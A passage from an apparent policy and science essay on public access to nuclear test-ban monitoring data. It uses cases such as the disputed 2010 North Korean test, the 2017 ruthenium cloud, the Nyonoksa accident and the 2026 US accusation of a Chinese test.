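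Requiring an advance copy is a mild form of prior review. A tsunami warning centre needs written permission to publish work that shows the data, while a vDEC author can publish once five working days pass without a reply. The members therefore trust scientists more than warning centres with publication, although they give the centres a continuous feed.

The ban on publishing raw data is much harder to defend for a study like Clemente and colleagues'. For each fireball they cut out one hour of recording, from 20 minutes before the signal to 40 minutes after it. For all 23 fireballs this comes to about a day of data, from two stations in Australia and the United States, spread over more than eight years. It is hard to see how posting it would have harmed anyone's security, and nobody could rebuild the archive from such fragments. They did print a graph of one unfiltered signal, which has the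 same information in a less useful form.

Radionuclide data are a harder case, because even one day's spectra might expose an industrial release. A rule could treat radionuclide data differently and still let authors deposit short stretches of seismic, underwater and infrasound recordings with their articles. The members would hardly need to change their policy, which already permits authors to publish the data their results require.

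## The disputed 2010 North Korean test and what outside scientists could check

In May 2010, instruments in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected traces of radioactive xenon and barium that specialists could not explain. In 2012 one of them argued publicly that North Korea had secretly tested a small nuclear device. This test would be in addition to the six that North Korea has declared. Scientists have disputed the claim ever since, using radioactivity readings and seismic recordings. Most of the radioactivity readings came from the IMS, so only people with government accounts or a contract could examine them in full, but many of the seismic recordings were already on the internet.

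### What the stations detected

Lars-Erik De Geer, who also wanted the CTBTO's Fukushima readings to be open to everyone, was among the experts who looked at the IMS readings from Japan and Russia. He recalled in Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* that everyone's conclusion was "Hell, we cannot explain them."

De Geer worked for a year on *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), which combined detections from four stations. The table gives the main detections in thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air (mBq/m³).

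| Station | Network | Main detections, May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | National | Xenon-133 at 2.45 and xenon-135 at 10.01 mBq/m³ on 13 May |
| Takasaki, Japan | IMS | Xenon-133 at up to 1.49 mBq/m³, 15 to 19 May |
| Okinawa, Japan | IMS | Barium-140 at up to 0.08 mBq/m³, with lanthanum-140, 15 to 23 May |
| Ussuriysk, Russia | IMS | Lanthanum-140 on three days, about ten times weaker than at Okinawa |

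De Geer could work from the original measurements from the IMS stations. For Geojin he had only figures that a South Korean legislator, Kim Seon-dong, had made public, so he had to estimate the sampling hours, uncertainties and detection limits from his experience with the same type of instrument.

### From isotopes to a nuclear test

The barium was the most important clue. An underground explosion leaves solids such as barium trapped in the rock. But fission also produces xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds that turns into barium-140 within minutes. If the gas escapes the ground within seconds, the barium forms in the open air and the wind can carry it to a distant filter. De Geer argued that only an explosion could drive the gas out that fast. A reactor accident would also have released iodine and tellurium, and the stations detected neither. He concluded that rock had held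 back everything except the gases.

De Geer also used the barium to date the fission. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the proportion of lanthanum rises for about a week and then levels off. From the first Okinawa sample, he calculated that the fission had happened at about 06:00 universal time on 11 May, with an uncertainty range that covered all of 10 and 11 May.

This result depended on correcting for an effect in the detector. Lanthanum often emits two gamma rays at once, and when both hit the detector, it registers them as a single ray of higher energy. Without the correction, De Geer's earliest possible date would have moved to the afternoon of 13 May, when Geojin was already collecting its sample. He calculated the correction with the secretariat's software and a detailed model of the Okinawa detector.

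At Geojin, the xenon-135 was four times as radioactive as the xenon-133. Xenon-135 loses half its radioactivity in about nine hours, so the ratio must have been some hundred times higher a few days earlier. In a power reactor, the ratio would be below 1. De Geer also used another program from the secretariat to trace the air at all four stations backwards, and found that it had passed over North Korea.

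A single explosion should also have produced a detectable amount of xenon-133m, a short-lived form of xenon-133, but nobody had reported any at Geojin. De Geer therefore proposed that some of the xenon-133 was left over from an earlier test in the same cavity. A North Korean newspaper had announced on 12 May that scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April, a national holiday, so he suggested that date for the first test. His argument for an earlier test relied on a detection limit he had estimated without seeing the Geojin data.

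He could not measure the size of the explosion from the radioactivity, because nobody knew what share of the gas had escaped. Instead, he based his upper limit on the absence of a seismic signal. An explosion in solid contact with the rock would have escaped detection only if it was smaller than about 50 tons of TNT, but one muffled by a cavity could have been as large as 200 tons. Scientific American reported 50 to 200 tonnes as his estimate of the yield, but the paper gives these numbers as upper limits.

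### Other explanations for the radioactivity

Critics suggested that the xenon and barium came from a reactor. De Geer says he examined the alternative sources carefully and found none that worked. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, tested De Geer's claim with his own xenon calculations and with HYSPLIT, a publicly available weather transport model. He could do this from Australia because De Geer had published the concentrations and sampling times.

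The lanthanum at Ussuriysk could also have had a separate origin. De Geer had once helped trace lanthanum-140 in Swedish air to Bourges in France, where decontamination experiments used reactor-made lanthanum. Such a source contains no barium, and the CTBTO had reported none at Ussuriysk. Analysts with access to the station's measurements later added three days of them together and found barium, which makes a common source for Okinawa and Ussuriysk much more likely. Nobody could have found the barium from the published concentrations.

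De Geer's explanation also no longer required two tests. In *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), published on 38 North, a website about North Korea, he called the two-test scenario his "biggest mistake from a credibility point of view", though he still thought it had been a valid hypothesis. He now argued that molten rock around a single explosion had trapped antimony and tellurium as it solidified. Both elements decay into xenon, so removing them changes the proportions of the xenon isotopes left in the gas. Trapping about half an hour after the explosion would explain the Geojin ratio.

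The same article has a better basis for the yield, an estimate of how much gas escaped. Gerhard Wotawa made this estimate with the method he had used for Fukushima. The later release, of xenon-133, matched a fission yield of about 20 tons. Since some gas must have stayed underground, De Geer thought the total could well have been around 100 tons. This figure depends on the transport model and on the assumption that North Korea was the source, but not on the lack of a seismic signal.

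However, his argument had become more flexible. In 2012 he had explained why the filters showed no cerium-141, whose parent gas has a half-life of less than two seconds. When laboratories later found traces of cerium-141, he used them to calculate that the gas had escaped within ten seconds. Both explanations are physically reasonable, but because his theory could account for either result, the traces are weaker evidence for it.

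### How open seismology works

Seismologists need recordings from several places to locate an earthquake, and the nearest stations are often in other countries, so they began exchanging data long before the test ban. The International Federation of Digital Seismographic Networks requires its members to provide "free and open access to their data". One of the largest open systems is the Global Seismographic Network, which also supplies data to the tsunami centre in Hawaii. It has about 150 stations that record ground motion continuously, and a public archive in the United States stores the recordings.

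Many national earthquake agencies also publish their recordings, while others release only lists of earthquakes or nothing. The International Seismological Centre's bulletin gives the times and locations of known earthquakes, and its analysts finish reviewing it about two years after the events. But someone looking for an event that everyone missed needs the continuous recordings.

Some stations serve both the open networks and the IMS. The one at Ala-Archa in Kyrgyzstan, for example, belongs to the Global Seismographic Network, and the treaty lists it as an auxiliary IMS station. Researchers would need a contract to get its recordings from the CTBTO, but they can download them from the public archive.

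The open networks also have stations where the IMS has none. In Eos' *Could Seismic Networks Reveal Hard-to-Detect Nuclear Tests?*, the seismologist Koper praised the IMS data but called the network sparse and said explosions below 100 tons were a challenge for it. He wanted monitoring agencies to use open regional data more. Seismologists have used such data in other disputes, including the one over a 2020 event near China's Lop Nor test site.

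### A search of five days of recordings

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, checked De Geer's claim with recordings from Mudanjiang, an open, non-IMS station in north-eastern China about 370 kilometres from the North Korean test site. They searched the three days around 15 April and the two days in May that De Geer had proposed.

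They used a method that can find signals too weak to see by eye. Waves from two explosions at nearly the same place travel the same path and arrive with nearly the same pattern. The team took the Mudanjiang recording of the 2009 test as a template and calculated how well it matched the continuous recording at each moment. They repeated this with the 2006 test. As a trial, they used the 2006 template to look for the 2009 explosion, and the match stood out at the right time.

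In the five days from 2010 they found nothing comparable. The best matches were about a third as strong as in the trial, and the two templates gave them at different times, as one would expect from noise. The team calculated that any explosion near the test site must have had a magnitude below 1.15 on the April days and 1.39 on the May days. To convert this to a yield Y, in thousands of tons, they used a formula from Norwegian seismologists:

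magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 log Y

A magnitude of 1.39 corresponds to about 0.15 tons. De Geer's 50-ton explosion would have had a magnitude of about 3.3, producing a signal roughly 80 times larger than the limit. The team was more cautious and ruled out only explosions above about one ton. The station's archive supported that conclusion with clear recordings of four chemical explosions of one to two tons from a 1998 survey in the region.

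The limit applies to an explosion in solid contact with the rock, and De Geer argued that seismologists had not yet openly discussed muffled explosions. He estimated that a room of 3,000 cubic metres could muffle a 100-ton explosion, and that miners could dig such a room without attracting much notice. Schaff and colleagues also acknowledged that they couldn't rule out an explosion of about a ton. If De Geer's test took place elsewhere in North Korea, the limit rose to a local magnitude of about 2.

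Paul Richards, one of the three, thought the claim was dangerous. "There could be consequences to a false alarm—you could start a war," he told State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site. He responded by testing the claim in public with data that others could download, much as the scientific societies had recommended in 1999.

### A signal nine minutes after the search ended

The search stopped at midnight universal time on 11 May. Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, in *Seismological evidence for a low-yield nuclear test on 12 May 2010* (2015), reported a small event at 00:08:45 on 12 May, using Chinese stations only 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site. They too matched recordings of earlier tests against new ones, but they combined the results from all the stations for each point on a grid of possible locations and chose the point with the best match, which was less than a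 kilometre from the 2009 test.

They estimated the magnitude at 1.44 and the yield at 2.9 tons, give or take 0.8. The Norwegian formula alone would give less than 0.2 tons for this magnitude. A deeply buried explosion makes weaker waves than a shallow one of the same size, so they corrected for an assumed depth of 230 metres, which made their yield about 16 times higher. They classed the event as an explosion because its P waves, which compress the rock, were strong relative to its S waves, which shear it.

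To estimate how precisely they could locate such a weak event, Zhang and Wen simulated a tiny test in *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test*. They scaled recordings of the 2013 North Korean test down to about a fifteen-thousandth of their size and added the background noise from 12 May 2010.

De Geer welcomed the result because the time fell just after his window, but it weakened the connection to the North Korean fusion announcement. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the first media report of the announcement came more than seven hours before the event. De Geer put the announcement at around midnight, based on a Reuters reporter who had seen the text arrive, but he still called it the weakest part of his argument.

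Other scientists could not download Zhang and Wen's recordings, so they looked for the event in data they could get. *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* (2015), a poster at a CTBTO conference, reported some confirming evidence. Sean Ford and William Walter of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found the event in recordings from the NECESS Array, a temporary network in north-eastern China whose data were openly available. But they thought a test of that size at that place should also have shown up in IMS recordings, and it had not. They concluded that either the yield was below one ton or the location was wrong by several kilometres.

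### Earthquake or explosion

Kim, Richards and colleagues replied in December 2016 with *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They congratulated Zhang and Wen on finding the event but concluded that it looked like an earthquake. Besides the open data, they used recordings from the Dongbei network, which operated in north-eastern China from 2004 to 2011. Its former head, Kin-Yip Chun, gave them the recordings on request.

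They used the arrival times of the waves to place the event between 4 and 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test. This would explain why the template method had failed at other stations, because two signals stop matching when their sources are more than a few kilometres apart. The Mudanjiang recording did not help, because waves from a different event seem to have arrived at the same time.

The team then tried to identify the event from its P and S waves. Earthquakes make stronger S waves, relative to P waves, than explosions do. The team measured the ratio of P to S at several frequencies for 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions recorded at Mudanjiang, and calculated the combination of ratios that best separated the two groups. This worked best between 6 and 9 cycles per second. It classified all 24 events correctly, with an estimated error rate of about 0.6 percent when the team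 used all three directions of ground motion. It also correctly classified the 2006 and 2009 nuclear tests using data from the Dongbei stations. It classified the May 2010 event as an earthquake.

The team also applied its formula to Zhang and Wen's own data, reading the ratios off a graph in the published article, and the result again indicated an earthquake. The team thought muffling could not explain the event's low ratio of P to S waves, because a well-muffled explosion should have an even higher ratio than an ordinary one.

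They reported a weakness in their method. They had developed the formula at one station and applied it to others. When they tried the reverse, developing a formula with NECESS Array data and applying it to Mudanjiang, it classified about half of the earthquakes as explosions. They attributed this to the array's poor data quality and the small number of known events. They called their conclusion preliminary and said they had no rigorous proof that the event was an earthquake.

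### Who could check which evidence

The Mudanjiang recordings were public, so anyone with the necessary skill could repeat the search by Schaff and colleagues and extend it past midnight. The NECESS Array recordings were also public, and the Dongbei recordings were available if their owner agreed. Only Zhang and Wen's recordings from the Chinese stations remained closed to other researchers, which mattered less because the same waves had reached open instruments. Seismic evidence is hard to monopolise because a state that closes its own stations can't stop the waves from reaching its neighbours.

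A plume of gas reaches only a few stations, and the network had just 27 xenon stations in September 2011. Authorized users could examine the original measurements from the three IMS stations. Other scientists could apply for a vDEC contract, although the members' rule against giving contractors products for "specific verification cases" might have stopped them. Outsiders had only the legislator's figures for Geojin. Wright could check where the plume had come from. However, a scientist without the Okinawa measurements couldn't check the date, which would shift by days if De Geer had corrected the detector readings wrongly.

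The CTBTO did not settle the matter either. Schaff and colleagues noted that a member state would have had to request a formal analysis from the International Data Centre, and they knew of no analysis of IMS seismic data that tested De Geer's claim.

Under the restrictions, a scientist with access to the data could still make a public accusation in a journal, but fewer people could test it. Access to seismic recordings exposed weak points in each argument, such as a disputed location or a formula that works at one station and fails at another. It did not produce agreement about the event, which was close to the limit of what the instruments could detect.

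### Where the dispute stands

The most recent seismic study, *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025), uses recordings from the same Dongbei network as Kim and colleagues but contradicts their finding. It places the event within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test and classifies it as a small explosion. It relies on a new set of reference earthquakes and explosions that the researchers built with machine-learning software and checked against satellite images. They found that the signs of an explosion vary with magnitude, noise and station, and concluded that analysts should classify events separately at each station, which addresses the weak point in the earlier method.

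The radioactivity is still the stronger evidence for a test, because nobody has offered a convincing alternative source for the barium. But the event of 12 May may not have been an explosion, since a test could have been too well muffled for the available stations to detect. The yield is also uncertain. The xenon suggests an explosion of 20 tons or more, which would have needed considerable muffling to look like one of about a ton.

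Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, gave the verdict "Not proven" in *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (The National Interest). He noted that an on-site inspection could have settled the question if the treaty had been in force and North Korea had joined it. An inspection would be much harder now because the xenon-133 decayed long ago, and inspectors would have to distinguish any remaining debris from that of the four declared tests North Korea has since carried out at the same site.

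## Public announcements and silent stations, 2017 to 2020

The secretariat in Vienna stayed out of the scientists' dispute over North Korea, but between 2017 and 2020 it told the public about some events that had nothing to do with nuclear tests: a lost submarine, an explosion at a Russian missile range and traces of reactor isotopes in Stockholm. After the Russian explosion, several of Russia's stations stopped sending data.

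### What the secretariat may announce

The treaty's articles on data do not mention public announcements, so they leave open whether the organisation's head may tell a reporter that a station has detected something.

In practice the heads of such bodies have a good deal of freedom. *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compares the CTBTO with the IAEA and the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. It describes the head of each organisation as a public face who can have more influence in a crisis than many small member states. The CTBTO has even criticised nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed the treaty.

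The limit is political, because according to UNIDIR a secretariat cannot risk losing the complete confidence of a major power. José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons body, lost his post in 2002, one year into his second term. An international tribunal later ruled in his favour, but by then the organisation had gone through a serious political and financial crisis.

Lassina Zerbo, a scientist from Burkina Faso, was the CTBTO's executive secretary throughout these years and often made announcements on Twitter. His successor, Robert Floyd, answered reporters' questions about the alleged Chinese test in a statement that the CTBTO (2026) published.

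### The submarine San Juan

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic on 15 November 2017 with 44 people on board. Its last confirmed contact was about 600 kilometres off the coast, according to *Contribution to the search of the missing Argentine submarine ARA San Juan* (2019), a CTBTO conference abstract. The secretariat searched its recordings for anything that might help.

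Hydroacoustic stations at Ascension Island in the Atlantic and the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean had recorded an unusual signal that day. Each station has groups of underwater microphones, which let analysts calculate the direction a signal came from, as they do with infrasound arrays. The two directions crossed near the submarine's last known position. With only one station, the analysts would have had a direction but a much less certain distance. They were lucky to have both, because the CTBTO had certified the Crozet station, the last of the eleven hydroacoustic stations, only in June 2017.

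The search still took about a week. The software looks for nuclear explosions, which are far louder, so engineers had to sort through thousands of possible signals by hand and write new programs to filter out other noise. The CTBTO (2017) explained this in a public statement, which also gave the time of the event (13:51 GMT) and its coordinates to a hundredth of a degree, but it did not release the recordings.

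WTKR's *Clock ticks in search for missing Argentine submarine* (2017) reported that an Argentine navy spokesman mentioned a new noise on Wednesday 22 November, a day before the CTBTO confirmed that its stations had detected it. The navy called the sound "consistent with an explosion". Mario Zampolli, a CTBTO engineer, was more careful, agreeing in Daily Sabah's *Nuclear test ban body heard noise near last known position* (2017) that an explosion was possible but saying there was no certainty. The secretariat treated the submarine much as it would treat a suspected test, giving a place and a time and leaving the government to judge the cause.

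On 1 December the Argentine navy set off an explosive charge near the submarine's last known position, which gave analysts a signal of known origin to compare with the first one. A search company found the wreck in the same part of the ocean in November 2018.

The secretariat decided to look for the signal and publish what it found. Its statement noted that all signatories, including Argentina, have access to the data, but cited no rule that allowed it to inform the public. A submarine's position is information about military activity, so a strict reader of the treaty could have objected. Nobody had a reason to, since the Argentine authorities wanted help.

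Britain and France, which host the two stations, could have withheld the recordings. Argentina hosts neither, so if its navy had wanted to hide the loss, it could only have asked the test ban organization in Vienna to keep quiet. Even then, other signatories with good analysts would have had the same recordings.

### The ruthenium cloud

In late September and October 2017, stations across the northern hemisphere detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal with no natural source. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues note in *Source Localization of Ruthenium-106 Detections in Autumn 2017 Using Inverse Modelling* that both national networks and the IMS detected it, along with the shorter-lived ruthenium-103. Neither isotope has a measurable background in the air worldwide, so even a faint reading was evidence of a release.

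No government reported a release of ruthenium, but laboratories pooled their results and published them in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019), whose many co-authors include Lars-Erik De Geer. According to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, about 70 experts contributed more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries. That is more than twice the number of radionuclide stations the IMS will have worldwide.

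The readings ranged from a few ten-millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre to more than 0.15 becquerels. None was dangerous, but such levels over such a large area implied a considerable release.

The laboratories had sampled the air for different lengths of time, which made their figures hard to compare. If a filter ran for seven days and the cloud was overhead for only one, the concentration on that day was seven times the weekly average the filter gave. Masson and colleagues therefore estimated how long the cloud had stayed at each place and recalculated the concentrations.

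Masson and colleagues used the proportion of the two ruthenium isotopes to date the fission to about two years earlier, much as De Geer had dated the Okinawa sample from its barium and lanthanum. There were no other radioactive isotopes alongside the ruthenium, which an accident in a running reactor could not easily explain. They concluded that the ruthenium had probably escaped at a late stage in the reprocessing of spent fuel, perhaps during the production of a strong cerium source for a physics experiment. A later study, summarised by ChemistryViews, found that the ruthenium's isotopes fitted fuel from a VVER, a Russian-designed type of reactor.

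The main suspect was Mayak, a reprocessing complex in the southern Urals, but Russia denied that it was the source. Safecast, a volunteer group that measures radiation, pointed out in *Honor among nuclear neighbors* (2020) that Mayak had been a leading suspect from the start, but that researchers needed two and a half years to assemble the detailed evidence. Without access to the site, they still could not be completely certain that Mayak was responsible.

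As usual, only governments and researchers with a contract had access to the IMS readings. The readings would have been useful to others because a 24-hour IMS filter dates the cloud's arrival more precisely than a weekly sample does. But Europe's national networks were dense enough to reconstruct the event without them.

National authorities and laboratories released measurements from their own equipment, so the Commission's rules did not apply and no international body had to approve the publication. Russia could refuse access to its plants and withhold its own readings, but the cloud had already reached filters that other governments controlled.

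### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The defence ministry first said radiation was normal, but Russia's weather agency, Roshydromet, then reported up to 16 times the usual level in the nearby city of Severodvinsk (Euronews, 2019).

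The CTBTO first commented publicly on 10 August. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that four CTBTO stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. One was a seismic station and three were infrasound stations, so only radionuclide data could show what had been inside the missile. Russia had seven radionuclide stations in the network.

Five of them then stopped sending data. The table compares the dates with a plume simulation that Zerbo posted on 18 August. The arrival times come from the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, a scientist's running account of the accident.

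| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Back by 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Not reported |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Not reported |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Not reported |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15 to 18 August | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Yes |

Three of the stations stopped within about a day of when the plume should have reached them. The simulation assumed a release, so it does not prove that anything radioactive arrived.

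Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the odds of such a coincidence. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports his conclusion that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within a few days, and even less likely to do so just after a nearby accident.

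The stations may not have failed independently, since one fault in a shared network could silence several at once. Russia claimed more or less this. But a single fault doesn't easily explain why stations dropped out on different days while two others kept sending data. Anne Pellegrino, another Middlebury expert, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results. Peleduy and Bilibino did send their missing data once they were back, so at least those two had kept recording.

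Zerbo's own remarks were diplomatic. On 18 August he wrote that his staff were analysing data from stations on or near the plume's possible path and dealing with "technical problems" at two of them, as The Fiji Times reported. He added that all data were available to member states. Two days later he announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). He never accused Russia of switching anything off, but readers could infer it from the map and the list of stations.

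Russia objected the same day. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that handing over data from national stations was "entirely voluntary for any country" and that the accident lay outside the CTBTO's mandate. According to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019), Russia accused the organisation of meddling by informing the public. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not know whom the stations reported to.

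Ryabkov was right about the law as it stood. In *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019), a CTBTO spokesperson conceded that data sharing is "not binding", partly because the treaty is not in force. Once the treaty enters into force, Article IV, paragraph 3 will oblige every State Party to provide data from its IMS stations, whatever the cause of an event. Until then the CTBTO depends on goodwill and on agreements with host states about running the stations. At the end of 2020 only 49 of the 89 host states had signed such an agreement, and 41 of these agreements were in force, according to the CTBTO's annual report.

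His complaint about the mandate is harder to judge. The CTBTO exists to look for nuclear explosions, and the treaty tells it to protect the confidentiality of military activities, which include missile tests. But the treaty was not in force, so its confidentiality clauses bound the secretariat no more than its duty to provide data bound Russia. Zerbo also revealed little about the missile. He published a weather calculation and the fact that some stations were not sending data, and shared any radionuclide readings only with governments.

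Russia could not hide the blast, because instruments elsewhere recorded it. Jeffrey Lewis argued in *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (Dawn, 2019) that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. That is true of sound and tremors but much less so of radioactivity. In Zerbo's simulation, the plume had reached only one station outside Russia, in Ulaanbaatar, by 18 August, ten days after the explosion. By then the short-lived isotopes, which are the most informative about a reactor, would have largely decayed. Digital signatures on IMS data show tampering but don't help when a station sends nothing.

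Some of the missing information came from Russia. Later in August, Roshydromet listed four isotopes it had found in Severodvinsk, including barium-140 and strontium-91. The isotopes confirmed that fission had taken place, which made a reactor much more likely than a simple radioactive heat source. Pollack thought the list revealed little else about the engine.

The IAEA also had little information. A 1986 convention requires states to report accidents that could spread radioactivity across borders, but Russia told the agency that the convention did not apply because the site was not a peaceful nuclear facility. The Kyiv Post's *Ukraine concerned about lack of data after radioactive incident in Russia* reported that Ukraine had publicly expressed concern about the missing station data. Neither Ukraine nor any other member had a formal way to make Russia send the data.

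### The Stockholm message

The next announcement concerned far smaller amounts of radioactivity. On 22 and 23 June 2020, the IMS station in Stockholm detected caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103. Zerbo announced the detection on Twitter on 26 June, with a map of where the material could have come from in the 72 hours before it was detected. Most of the area was in Russia, but it included parts of Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway. ScienceAlert's *Unexpected radiation spike detected over Europe, authorities say* (2020) reported that he wrote that the isotopes probably had a civil source and that the CTBTO had no mandate to identify the exact origin.

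Zerbo named the isotopes but did not give the amounts. The public could get amounts from Finland's radiation authority, which had put its readings for Helsinki online. According to IRSN (2020), the French radiation safety institute, the highest was 21.5 millionths of a becquerel of caesium-134 per cubic metre, about 7,000 times less than the strongest ruthenium readings of 2017. Three days before Zerbo's message, Sweden had also announced an earlier detection on the island of Gotland.

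The orange area on the map showed where the release could have started, and most places inside it had released nothing. Some readers took the area for a radioactive cloud over northern Europe. Safecast thought a dotted outline would have been clearer.

Zerbo's message also set off an official inquiry. Reporters asked the IAEA about it the same day, and on 27 June the agency wrote to 44 states in the European region. It asked for their measurements, and asked whether they knew of a release and whether it could name them in public. IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020) reports that 37 of these states had replied by 2 July and that ten others had volunteered information. Only Estonia, Finland and Sweden had found unusual levels. None of the states that replied, including Russia, said it knew of an event on its territory that could explain those levels.

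The IAEA concluded from the mixture of isotopes that the source was probably a reactor, either running or under maintenance. There was too much caesium-134, which loses half its radioactivity in about two years, for the source to be old fuel in a storage pool. But the IAEA could not locate the source without a report from the state responsible. IRSN could not pinpoint it with simulations either, although they showed that an area from western Russia to Scandinavia was plausible.

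Russian officials denied any incident. The company that runs Russia's nuclear power stations said the two in the north-west were working normally, and Peskov said the country's monitoring had registered no emergency. Officials cited in RFE/RL's *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident Following Detection Of Isotopes In Northern Europe* (2020) disputed the finding but did not question Zerbo's right to publish it. This was a marked change from the previous August. One possible reason is that the message described isotopes over Sweden and did not mention a Russian weapon or the state of Russia's monitoring stations.

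The secretariat again made the decision to publish the map, and the only limit it stated was that it would not name a source. The IAEA was more cautious and asked states to agree before it published their information. Its task was different, since it was collecting national measurements that governments had no duty to supply, while the secretariat already had the Stockholm reading in Vienna.

Sweden, as the host, could have cut off the Stockholm station before the sample was measured, but it had already told the public about its own detection. Russia had no power over the station and could only have raised the matter in the Commission, whose members oversee the secretariat, after the map was public.

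## The alleged Chinese test of June 2020 and the 2026 dispute over it

On 22 June 2020, while the Stockholm station was picking up traces of caesium and ruthenium, a seismic station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan recorded a weak signal from western China. In February 2026 the United States said the signal came from a secret nuclear test.

The dispute also mattered for American testing policy. President Donald Trump had announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, points out that the American moratorium on testing has a clause permitting a return to testing if another state tests.

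### The accusation and the CTBTO's first answer

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the test through a technique called decoupling and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired the day before his speech. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that Washington had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. In 2019 it had only expressed concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site.

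A yield-producing test sets off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear powers also run experiments that compress plutonium without starting such a reaction, and the treaty allows these. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining reaction, however small. But the treaty's text doesn't define an explosion, and the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis said in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think the treaty permits very small reactions.

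On the day of the speech, Robert Floyd of the CTBTO said that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). He was responding to reports of tests "in the hundreds of tonnes", but DiNanno had used that figure for tests in preparation and had given no yield for the alleged 2020 test. Many readers will have concluded that the stations recorded nothing at all.

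### The signal at Makanchi

The State Department presented its evidence on 17 February, when assistant secretary Christopher Yeaw told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur, 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23, the Makanchi station's number in the monitoring network. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast. He would not estimate the yield or tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

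Floyd issued another statement the same day, reporting that the CTBTO's network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18 universal time. They were 12 seconds apart and located at 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

The two statements don't contradict each other. On 6 February Floyd denied that the network had found anything that looked like a test, and on 17 February he described two signals too weak to identify. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the second statement came more than ten days after the first, and suspected some communication between Washington and Vienna. A simpler explanation is that the CTBTO was answering reporters, who by then had a magnitude and a station to ask about. It presented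 the second statement as a reply to further media inquiries. Even so, the first statement would have misled fewer people if it had mentioned that the network also records events too weak to identify.

The coordinates are less precise than they look. The two points are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site, where Yeaw had placed the explosion. The CTBTO gave no margin of error. A single station of this kind can estimate a signal's direction, and it can estimate the distance to the source from the delay between the faster P waves and the slower S waves. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction moves the estimated source by about 60 kilometres. The coordinates therefore don't establish whether the signals came from the test site.

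A stronger event on the same day shows how far off such estimates can be. At 10:38 universal time, an earthquake or blast of about magnitude 4 shook northern Xinjiang. EMSC (2020), the European earthquake centre, located it using 17 stations and the IDC used 19 P-wave readings, but their positions differ by more than 40 kilometres.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

A bomb that explodes in tight contact with rock melts and crushes the rock around it and produces strong seismic waves. Decoupling means exploding the bomb in the middle of a large cavity. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it puts much less pressure on them. If the cavity is big enough, the rock mostly flexes and springs back, and the seismic waves are weak.

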